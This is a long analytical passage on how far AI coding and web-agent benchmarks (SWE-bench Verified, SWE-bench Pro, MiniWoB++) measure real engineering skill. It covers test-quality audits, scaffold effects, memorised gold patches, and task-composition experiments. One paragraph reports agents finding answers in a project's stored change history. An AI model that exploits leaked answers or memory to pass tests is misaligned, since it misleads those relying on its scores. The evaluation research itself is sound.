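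Brand and Denain conclude that Verified mainly tests whether an agent can navigate a Python project and fix small, clearly described problems. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Most software engineers work on private code that no model has trained on, so success on famous public projects may not carry over to their work.

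Sometimes the person reporting a bug also suggests a fix in the issue. Some researchers have called this a "solution leak" that makes the tasks unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often include suggestions, and that many projects ask for them. They are right that such issues are realistic, but an agent that adopts a suggested fix has done less diagnosis than one that started from a description of the symptoms, and both get the same score.

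Brand and Denain would take scores near the maximum as strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. That ability is useful, but it is much narrower than "software engineering", the usual label for these scores.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built a harder successor. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three groups:

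- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects, which most published scores use;
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones;
- 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups.

Deng and colleagues left out tasks whose fix was ten lines or fewer. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, roughly eight times as many lines as in Verified. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so none dominates as Django does in Verified. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, because they expected AI companies to be warier of training on them.

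Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite the vague tasks, which OpenAI had thrown out. Each Pro task comes with a rewritten description, a list of requirements and, where needed, the exact names of the functions that the tests will look for. The writers looked at the hidden tests when drawing up the requirements. An agent is therefore much less likely to fail because it gave a function a different name, but it also receives a more precise specification than most engineers ever get. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one. Pro is closer than Verified to real work in the size of its changes, but further from it in the clarity of its instructions.

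GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public set but only 15.7% of the startup set, and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business code. The models' familiarity with public projects could also explain some of it, despite the precautions over licences. Either way, the public score was a poor guide to how these models would do inside a company.

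### How the scores rose

The 1.96% score that Jimenez and colleagues reported for Claude 2 in 2023 means it solved about 45 of 2,294 tasks. A keyword search picked out files that seemed related to the issue, and Claude 2 read them and wrote a patch in one go, without working as an agent or running any code. In almost half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing. Over half of Claude 2's patches couldn't be applied, usually because of faulty formatting.

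Claude 2 still failed at more than nine repairs in ten when nearly all of the searching was done for it, so bad searching wasn't the main problem. It resolved 4.8% of the issues when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human had changed, and 5.9% when they also cut away most of the code around the lines to edit.

The table shows how much scores have changed since then. The more recent figures come from SWE-bench's news page, the trade publication R&D World (2026), and LLM Reference's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Pro*. The last two compiled their results from AI companies' reports.

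| Date | Model or agent | Benchmark | Resolve rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% | SWE-bench |
| February 2026 | best result so far | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% | R&D World |
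| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent | Pro | 43.6% | Deng and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Pro | 80.3% | R&D World |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pro | 93.0% | LLM Reference |

These scores don't form a single trend, because they weren't all measured on the same tasks. Moving from the original set to Verified could by itself double a score, as it did for GPT-4o.

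Progress on Verified seemed to be levelling off at the start of 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting its Verified scores because it had found flawed tests and leaked answers. Within four months the best score was above 95%, leaving about 22 of the 500 tasks unresolved. Verified is now saturated, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

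Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose even faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. How much of this reflects better models depends on the starting point. Deng and colleagues measured 43.6% with models from autumn 2025, which would make the rise 37 points instead of 57. The 23.3% may come from runs with tighter limits. For some of their analysis, Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of spending, and an agent stopped halfway through a repair gets no credit. A 37-point rise in well under a year is still remarkable, and Fable 5.2 has since added nearly 13 more. However, OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its advice to use them.

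### Better models and better scaffolds

A scaffold for SWE-bench lets the model search the project, read and edit files, and run code. SWE-agent, for example, shows a file 100 lines at a time and checks each edit for obvious errors. Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and then choose one, which takes more compute and tends to raise the score.

Early scores could depend more on the scaffold than on anything else. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

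Since then, models have improved enough to do well with a very simple scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, reached 65% in July 2025. A year earlier, GPT-4o had scored about half that with the best openly available scaffold OpenAI tried. Newer models probably account for most of the gain, because the scaffold became simpler while the score roughly doubled.

The clearest way to separate the two influences is to run the same models with different scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, did this on the public Pro tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, which offers a bare command line, with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool:

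| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |

Suppose a team moves from the smaller model on the bare command line to the larger model in Codex CLI, and its score rises by 16.4 points. If the team changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 12.4 points and the model 4.0. If it changes the model first, the model adds 12.2 and the scaffold 4.2. There is no single correct way to divide the gain between them, because a good scaffold makes up for some of a weaker model's failings and helps a stronger model less.

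Scaffolds can also change which company seems to be ahead. With the Terminus-2 scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the companies' own reports, which used their preferred set-ups, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench run a "Bash Only" comparison of language models, separate from their main leaderboard of complete systems.

Evaluation settings that seem minor also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results improved significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed how much text a model could process. On Pro, Deng and colleagues report a score of 41.8% for GPT-5 with SWE-agent, while Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists 36.3% for the same pairing. LLM Reference notes that Anthropic's report on Fable 5.2 doesn't name the scaffold used for its 93.0% score, so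 outsiders can't tell how much the scaffold contributed.

An employer who buys a coding tool gets the model and the scaffold together and may not care which one is responsible for its performance. But Brand and Denain warn that a scaffold tuned for SWE-bench may do worse on other code.

### The parts of engineering that the format leaves out

A SWE-bench task starts after someone has decided what to fix and ends when the tests have run. Much of an engineer's work comes before or after that:

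- **Choosing what to build.** Every task comes from a change that the maintainers accepted, so somebody had already judged the problem worth solving. An agent gets no credit for replying that the behaviour is intentional or that another bug is more urgent.
- **Clarifying the request.** Deng and colleagues point out that resolving an issue usually takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers. The agent has nobody to ask.
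- **Design.** Tests check what code does, not how well it fits the project. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues noticed that models made the narrowest change that might work, while the human fixes often improved the structure of the code and headed off future problems.
- **Review.** A contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch, while the agent submits once. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.
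- **Deployment.** The grader runs the code in an isolated copy of the project. The agent never has to release it to users, move their data to a new version or undo a release that went wrong.
- **Maintenance.** The project resets after every task, so an agent that leaves a mess behind never has to work in it.

SWE-bench also doesn't require the agent to write tests, which the human contributors did themselves. Deciding what a test should check often means deciding what the software should do, and in SWE-bench the contributors have already made that decision.

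Longer tasks could bring some of this back. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 software projects that take agents far longer than a bug fix, criticises existing benchmarks for sticking to single pull requests and small tickets. SWE-bench's creators have moved in a similar direction. In November 2025 they released CodeClash, which gives models a goal instead of a specified task, and in May 2026 they released ProgramBench, which requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

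## Audits of flawed tests and leaked answers

An automatic grader can reject a correct solution, which makes the agent look worse than it is, or accept a wrong one, which makes the agent look better. SWE-bench is prone to both mistakes because its tests come from pull requests. A contributor who fixes a bug writes tests to show the maintainers that this particular fix works, and the maintainers also read the code. The tests therefore don't have to accept other correct fixes or catch mistakes that the contributor didn't make.

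Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and an issue asks for a fix. The contributor makes the function return zero for an empty list and writes a test that expects zero. An agent that makes it return an empty value instead fails the test, though its fix may be just as sensible. Another agent makes the function return zero for every list. This breaks the function but passes the new test, and only an older test that averages actual numbers would catch the error.

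The effect on a score depends on how good the agent is. If *c* is the share of its attempts that are really correct, *r* the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and *w* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, then

measured success rate = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*w*

If a grader rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an agent that is right 10% of the time scores 17%, and an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 73%. The real gap of 80 points shrinks to 56 because accepting wrong attempts mostly raises the scores of weak agents, while rejecting correct ones mostly lowers the scores of strong agents.

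### Correct solutions that the tests reject

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified began with the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these tasks were extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable engineer, because of serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

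In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had different problems.

Pylint-4551, from a project that checks Python code for errors, is an example of needless detail. The issue asks for the project's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure to read "type hints", the notes programmers add to say what kind of data a variable holds. The human contributor happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. An agent whose code reads type hints correctly through a function with any other name fails, because the test file stops with an error before running any tests.

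The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the agent is asked to fix. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy *xⁿ* = *a* in arithmetic modulo *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The human contributor's pull request fixed this, dealt with two other issues, and made the function work when *p* isn't prime. The benchmark includes the tests for all three issues but gives the agent only one of the descriptions. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

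The 59.4% is the faulty share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of Verified's 500. The same rate shouldn't be applied to the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit. It audited tasks that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons for such failures, so the audited tasks were much more likely to be faulty than the rest. Even so, 16.4% is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of Verified's tasks had errors, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

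An agent that solved all the other tasks and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, so the faulty tasks could have accounted for most of the remaining failures. But Claude Mythos 5 later reached 95.5%, failing only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82.

The model may have done this without cheating. O3 had solved some of the audited tasks in some of its runs, so they were not all impossible, and OpenAI accepts that a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`. A better model might guess correctly more often, perhaps by studying how the project names its other functions. It might also remember the answer, and the score doesn't distinguish guessing from remembering.

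Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded on Hacker News in April 2026, when the best score was 93.9%. He agreed that Verified was saturated and said that every benchmark eventually is, but argued that it could still measure models with lower scores. He also pointed to newer benchmarks from his team. Other commenters noted that this doesn't answer OpenAI's main complaint, because a test that rejects correct work is faulty at any level of difficulty. Press's point about weaker models is stronger, because 82 faulty tasks are far too few to produce a gap as wide as the one between 40% and 90%.

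### Wrong solutions that the tests accept

OpenAI's method was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 would probably have solved those tasks every time and they would not have been among the 138. To find lenient tests, researchers have to examine the solutions that passed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, for about $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the official tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two researchers with software testing experience checked whether the original tests had missed something. The team found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the official tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

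One case comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The fix was meant to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The official test uses data with gaps in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the gaps from each input separately and stopped with an error if the results had different lengths. It passed the official test but would have failed for any user whose data had gaps only in *x*, which must be common.

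Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. SWE-bench picks the names of passing tests out of a text log, where some entries run over two lines. In one Django task, the program mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. It had mislabelled tests in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting the labels exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified that had counted as passes, a few of which were among the earlier 92. Together, the two kinds of correction changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard, and the agents from Amazon and devlo, previously first and second, tied for first place.

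In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-tested 877 patches by three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's grading. They ran all of each project's tests, including the files that the official grader skips, and 7.8% of the patches failed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

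They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and another fails. With it, they found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the gold patch in at least one situation. In one SymPy task, users could not create an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off, because SymPy wrongly rejected the coordinates as imaginary. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted imaginary ones.

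A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, mostly because neither the issue nor the project made clear what the code should do. Counting only the certain errors, they estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong and that accepting them raises the agents' resolve rates by a little over six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would be more than a quarter.

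These agents had resolve rates of 53% to 62%, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so the figures can't be subtracted from a score of 95%. Still, even a human-reviewed set of tests accepted a substantial number of bad repairs, which is the opposite of the error OpenAI studied.

### Answers in the training data

A model can also pass a test because it has seen the answer. Every SWE-bench Verified task comes from a public project, so the issue, the fix and any later discussion may be in a model's training data.

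OpenAI looked for evidence of this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all without extended reasoning, about each Verified task. GPT-5 was given the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to vary its questions and draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away.

All three models recalled material from at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix removed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of an issue about usernames in Django and the exact change that resolved it.

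GPT-5.2's example is the two-line Django fix from the previous section, which stops a login function before it searches for a missing username. OpenAI calls the model's answer the exact gold patch. The lines are correct, including the check for a missing password, but the model put them too early in the function, where they would lock out people who log in with an email address. So a model's recall of a fix can show that it has seen the answer even when the recalled patch would not work.

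Recall of this kind is good evidence that a task was in the training data, but much weaker evidence that memory raised the model's score. A model that has memorised a fix may also be able to solve the task without it, and a model that recites a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not produce it while working on the problem. OpenAI published examples from the probe but no count of the tasks each model could recall, so its results can't show how much memory raised the scores.

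The case of django-14725 is stronger evidence that a model used its memory during an actual attempt. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The setting is for forms that let people change existing records but not add new ones. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and that it should implement the setting now. An engineer working on the issue at the time could not have known this, because the setting did not yet exist. The model could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, which makes this sort of leak very hard to prevent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

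*The SWE-Bench Illusion* tests whether models can name the file containing a bug when given only the text of the issue. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. The gap could arise because models memorised the tasks or because they are generally familiar with the projects. Django is among the best-known Python projects, and an experienced Django developer could often guess the right file too. The difference between memorisation and familiarity matters less for predicting performance at work, because a model has neither advantage on a company's private code.

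Anthropic tried to measure directly how much memorisation affects scores. According to a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, another Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and allowed for lines that any competent programmer would write. Anthropic then removed every task that looked memorised for any of the models it was comparing. At the main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench, including Verified and Pro. The new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13.1 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

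This is fairly good evidence that copied patches did not produce most of the lead. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the method has two other weaknesses. It checks for copied text, so it could miss a model that had memorized only a name like `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself. It also compares two models that may both have been trained on the tasks, so it can't show how much memorization raised both scores. Memorization could easily explain a lead of two or three points on Verified, but not so easily one of 13.

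Press (2026) argues that public data does not make SWE-bench invalid, because scores were close to zero at first and so models had not memorised the answers. This is right about the early models, which resolved very few issues although much of the code had been public for years. But low scores in 2023 can't rule out memorisation by later models, which may retain more of their training data and have had more chances to encounter these tasks in training since the benchmark became famous. OpenAI's examples show that by 2025 some models had memorised some answers.

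### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder leaks in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from it. Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research and one of Pro's creators, agreed with the criticism and said that Verified's limitations had been "core motivations" for building Pro (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*).

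OpenAI then audited Pro as well. It published the results on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter studied the instructions, the tests and models' past attempts, and picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed:

- AI agents examined each suspicious task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that an engineer could work out. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
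- Five experienced engineers examined each suspicious task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that are too strict or check for requirements nobody could infer. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. A few descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

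Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both counts would miss any faults there.

The highest pass rate OpenAI cites for Pro is 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are not, so the model with that score must have passed some broken ones. The table gives the minimum number of broken tasks it passed, calculated on the generous assumption that it passed every task the reviewers didn't flag.

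| Score on the public tasks | Tasks passed | Least number passed of the 200 flagged by agents | Least number passed of the 249 flagged by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) | 587 | 56 | 105 |
| 93.0% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 680 | 149 | 198 |

Lenient tests explain only a minority of these passes. The agents identified lenient tests as the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even if Fable 5.2 passed all of those, it also passed well over a hundred tasks with other faults, such as tests for unstated requirements. Many of these may be difficult rather than impossible, because a strong model can infer the missing requirement from the rest of the project. Or the model may have known from its training data what the tests required. The roughly 93 tasks that separate the two scores could all be broken, so the improvement from 80.3% to 93.0% is poor evidence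 of better engineering.

In May 2026 another company, Datacurve, published an audit of Pro's grading. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, collected three attempts at each from ten configurations of leading models, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions that the language model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong.

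With those error rates in the formula above, an agent that is right half the time would score about 42%, and a perfect agent would score 76%. Yet at least three models have scored more than 76%. The 30 tasks may have had worse tests than the rest of Pro, or the judge may have counted too many solutions as correct. Newer models may also be unusually good at producing the particular solution that the tests expect. In any of these cases, Datacurve's rates are unsuitable for correcting the latest scores.

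Both auditors had something to gain. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. OpenAI was criticising a benchmark on which a rival's model held the record, though it had recommended that benchmark five months earlier. Their estimates should carry less weight than their examples, which anyone can check against the public tasks. One example is a test that expects two spaces where the instructions specify one.

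Agents have also found answers in a project's stored record of later changes. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason. To prevent the problem, Epoch AI deletes that record before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

### Grading errors in MiniWoB++

None of these audits covers MiniWoB++, so the evidence about its grading comes from its design and its scores. Its tasks are easier to grade than SWE-bench's. The code that generates the instruction "Forward Bob's message to Alice" also picks both names, so it only has to compare them with what the agent did, and nobody has to decide whether an unexpected solution is as good as the intended one.

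Synapse succeeded on 99.2% of attempts across 64 MiniWoB++ tasks, so the grader can have wrongly rejected at most 0.8% of those attempts. It might wrongly reject more attempts by an agent that has no examples of the tasks, since Synapse could have learned the grader's oddities from its examples. The 0.8% limit also doesn't apply to the benchmark's other tasks.

A high score doesn't similarly limit how many wrong answers the grader could have accepted. On a page with five buttons, an agent that clicks at random will press the right one a fifth of the time and get full credit. The best-documented fault is in the distorted-text task, where the DOM contains the answer, so an agent can type the correct string without reading the picture.

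Leaked answers are less of a concern in MiniWoB++ than in SWE-bench, because only a task's template carries over from training to testing, and researchers intended this overlap.

### What better tests would leave unchanged

Correcting every faulty test in Verified would make its scores a more accurate measure of how often agents fix small bugs in a dozen public Python projects. It would not make the tasks more representative of real work, because an audit checks whether each task is graded correctly, not whether it resembles what people do in their jobs.

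Some of the faults come from the tasks' resemblance to real work. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work with each other, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match. In the SymPy project, a contributor who fixed one of the three `nthroot_mod` issues could have read the other two, or a maintainer could have asked for fixes to them in review. The agent gets only one description and can't ask anyone for more detail, which makes the same task unfair.

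A benchmark designer can remove the unfairness by writing out every requirement, as Scale AI tried to do for SWE-bench Pro, but this makes the tasks somewhat less realistic. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should produce better tests, though the developers will have to decide how much of the ambiguity of real work to keep.

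## Experiments that make the tasks more realistic

Even a correctly graded benchmark task may be easier than similar office work. To find out how much easier, researchers can make one feature of the benchmark more realistic, keep the same tasks and grader, and run the same agents again. Any change in the score should then come from that feature, apart from some chance variation between runs.

Comparing scores from two different benchmarks can't isolate a cause in this way. For instance, Synapse did far worse on Mind2Web than on MiniWoB++, but the pages, instructions and scoring all differed. Benchmarks with newly written tasks have the same drawback.

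### Joining MiniWoB tasks together

In most MiniWoB++ tasks, the agent has to do one thing, while an errand on a real website usually involves several. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced 50 longer tasks, each made by joining two to eight MiniWoB tasks, most of which agents already did well. In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to tick some boxes, then enter a password, then close a pop-up window. It succeeds only if it completes every part. The joined tasks take 7.2 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the original tasks and 7.7 for Mind2Web's tasks on real websites.

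A second set of 50 tasks gives the same instructions in reverse order, so "do A, and then do B" becomes "do B, after doing A".

Furuta and colleagues tested two kinds of agents. Prompted agents, such as RCI and Synapse, rely on a few worked examples, while fine-tuned agents, such as HTML-T5, have trained on many demonstrations. Both kinds had examples of the single tasks but not of the tasks made by combining them.

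| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Joined, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average of three (GPT-3.5) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++, the best fine-tuned agent | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

The prompted agents with GPT-3.5 beat the average fine-tuned agent by almost nine points on single tasks but trailed it by 30 points on joined tasks. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the prompting methods were fitted too closely to the original tasks. When the instruction was to select the option "yE" and then enter "Juan" in a text box, Synapse typed both into the box.

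The fine-tuned agents' performance dropped more when the instructions gave the steps in reverse order. They had been trained only on instructions that listed them from first to last.

### More chances to fail, or something worse?

Some fall in the success rate is inevitable when tasks are combined, because the agent has to complete every part. If an agent completes each part 94% of the time, and success on one part doesn't affect the next, it should complete both parts of a two-part task 0.94² of the time, or about 88%. The table compares rates calculated this way with the actual results for RCI with GPT-4. "Easy" and "medium" refer to how well earlier agents had done on the single tasks.

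| Type of joined task | Number of tasks | Expected if parts are independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy parts | 20 | 88% | 71.5% |
| Three easy parts | 10 | 83% | 57.0% |
| Four to eight easy parts | 5 | 69% | 58.4% |
| One easy and one medium part | 10 | 88% | 45.0% |
| Two to four parts, with a change of page | 5 | 85% | 11.6% |

RCI did worse than expected on every type. The expected results are rough estimates because they use the agent's average over all the single tasks, which is probably too high for the medium parts and, if anything, too low for the easy ones.

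The number of parts doesn't explain the pattern very well, since RCI did about as well on four to eight parts as on three. Particular combinations seem to matter more. RCI with GPT-4 always succeeded at pressing a button and then closing a dialog box, but succeeded only 10% of the time at filling in a form and then logging in. It also did very badly when the page changed partway through, as when a login form leads to an inbox, but the fine-tuned HTML-T5++ completed about 70% of those tasks.

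All of these models are now old, but *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with somewhat newer ones. It uses 600 joined tasks, 100 for each length from three parts to eight. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 85% of the three-part tasks but only 19% of the eight-part ones. GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 46%. If the parts were independent and equally difficult, the three-part scores would imply about 65% and 92% on eight parts, so both models again did much worse than the added parts alone would explain.

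The paper's proposed method raised the eight-part scores to 61% and 88%, close to the independent predictions. Most of the extra loss was therefore avoidable without changing the model.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds the same pattern in other long tasks. One possible explanation in the review is that agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. But the calculation above already assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. To do worse than the calculation predicts, an agent must also make more mistakes per part as the task gets longer, perhaps because it has to keep track of a longer instruction and a more crowded page.

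Some of Pham-Dinh and colleagues' results fit this account. After training, their small model did well on single-skill exercises, but within whole tasks it carried out only 45.1% of the required skills, almost the same as before training. The two sets of exercises differed, though, and the model's tendency to stop early probably explains part of the gap.

All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial progress. *ChainWorld* (2026) joins tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary jobs on a desktop computer, into chains. Agents often did useful work on parts of a chain but failed to complete all of it. Some produced roughly the right file but missed a detail that the grader checked. A person could finish some of this work quickly, so a failed chain can still be useful to an employer.

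### MiniWoB scores beside scores on realistic websites

Another way to judge MiniWoB is to see whether agents that do well on it also do well on more realistic sites. This comparison shows how far one score predicts another, but it can't show which difference between the benchmarks matters. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, tested nine models on MiniWoB, WebArena and WorkArena with the same evaluation software. WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a program that companies use to manage records and internal requests, and the basic ones include creating a record and ordering an item from a catalogue.

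| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | WorkArena, basic tasks | WorkArena, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 51.2% | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 41.5% | 57.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.1% | 24.1% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Lù and Reddy made the other three models by training the smallest Qwen models on successful attempts by Gemini 3 Pro. All nine models rank in the same order on MiniWoB and WebArena, apart from one tie on WebArena. This agreement is closer than MiniWoB's toy pages would suggest. But seven of the nine are Qwen models of different sizes, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

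MiniWoB separates the models much less clearly than WorkArena does. The two Gemini models differ by 0.6 points on MiniWoB and by 21.2 points on basic WorkArena tasks, so their MiniWoB scores would be little help to an office manager choosing between them.

Improvements on MiniWoB don't carry over to WorkArena in proportion either. Training raised the 2B model's MiniWoB score by 26.8 points but its basic WorkArena score by only 2.5. The 9B model gained 5.8 points on MiniWoB and 18.2 on basic WorkArena.

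The more realistic tasks aren't always harder. Gemini 3 Pro did better on basic WorkArena tasks than on MiniWoB, which includes puzzles and dragging exercises that business forms seldom require. Gemini's MiniWoB score can't be compared with Synapse's, because Lù and Reddy used a fuller set of 125 task types.

### What developers type to a coding agent

SWE-bench's tasks already come from real projects, so experiments on it have mostly changed the task descriptions. These are GitHub issues, which people write for strangers, often using a template. People tend to write less when chatting with a coding agent.

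For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected these chats from developers who had installed a tool that records their sessions and had agreed to publish the results. By September 2026 the collection included almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers are early adopters working on open-source code, so their habits may not be typical.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared such requests with SWE-bench tasks. They started with an earlier version of the collection, which had 5,851 sessions, and kept the first request from each session if it asked for new code or help with a bug. This left 1,589 requests. More than half of these weren't really the user's own writing, and most of that text came from plans an agent had drafted or wording a tool had inserted. The researchers removed these requests and compared the remaining 718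 with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: the desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
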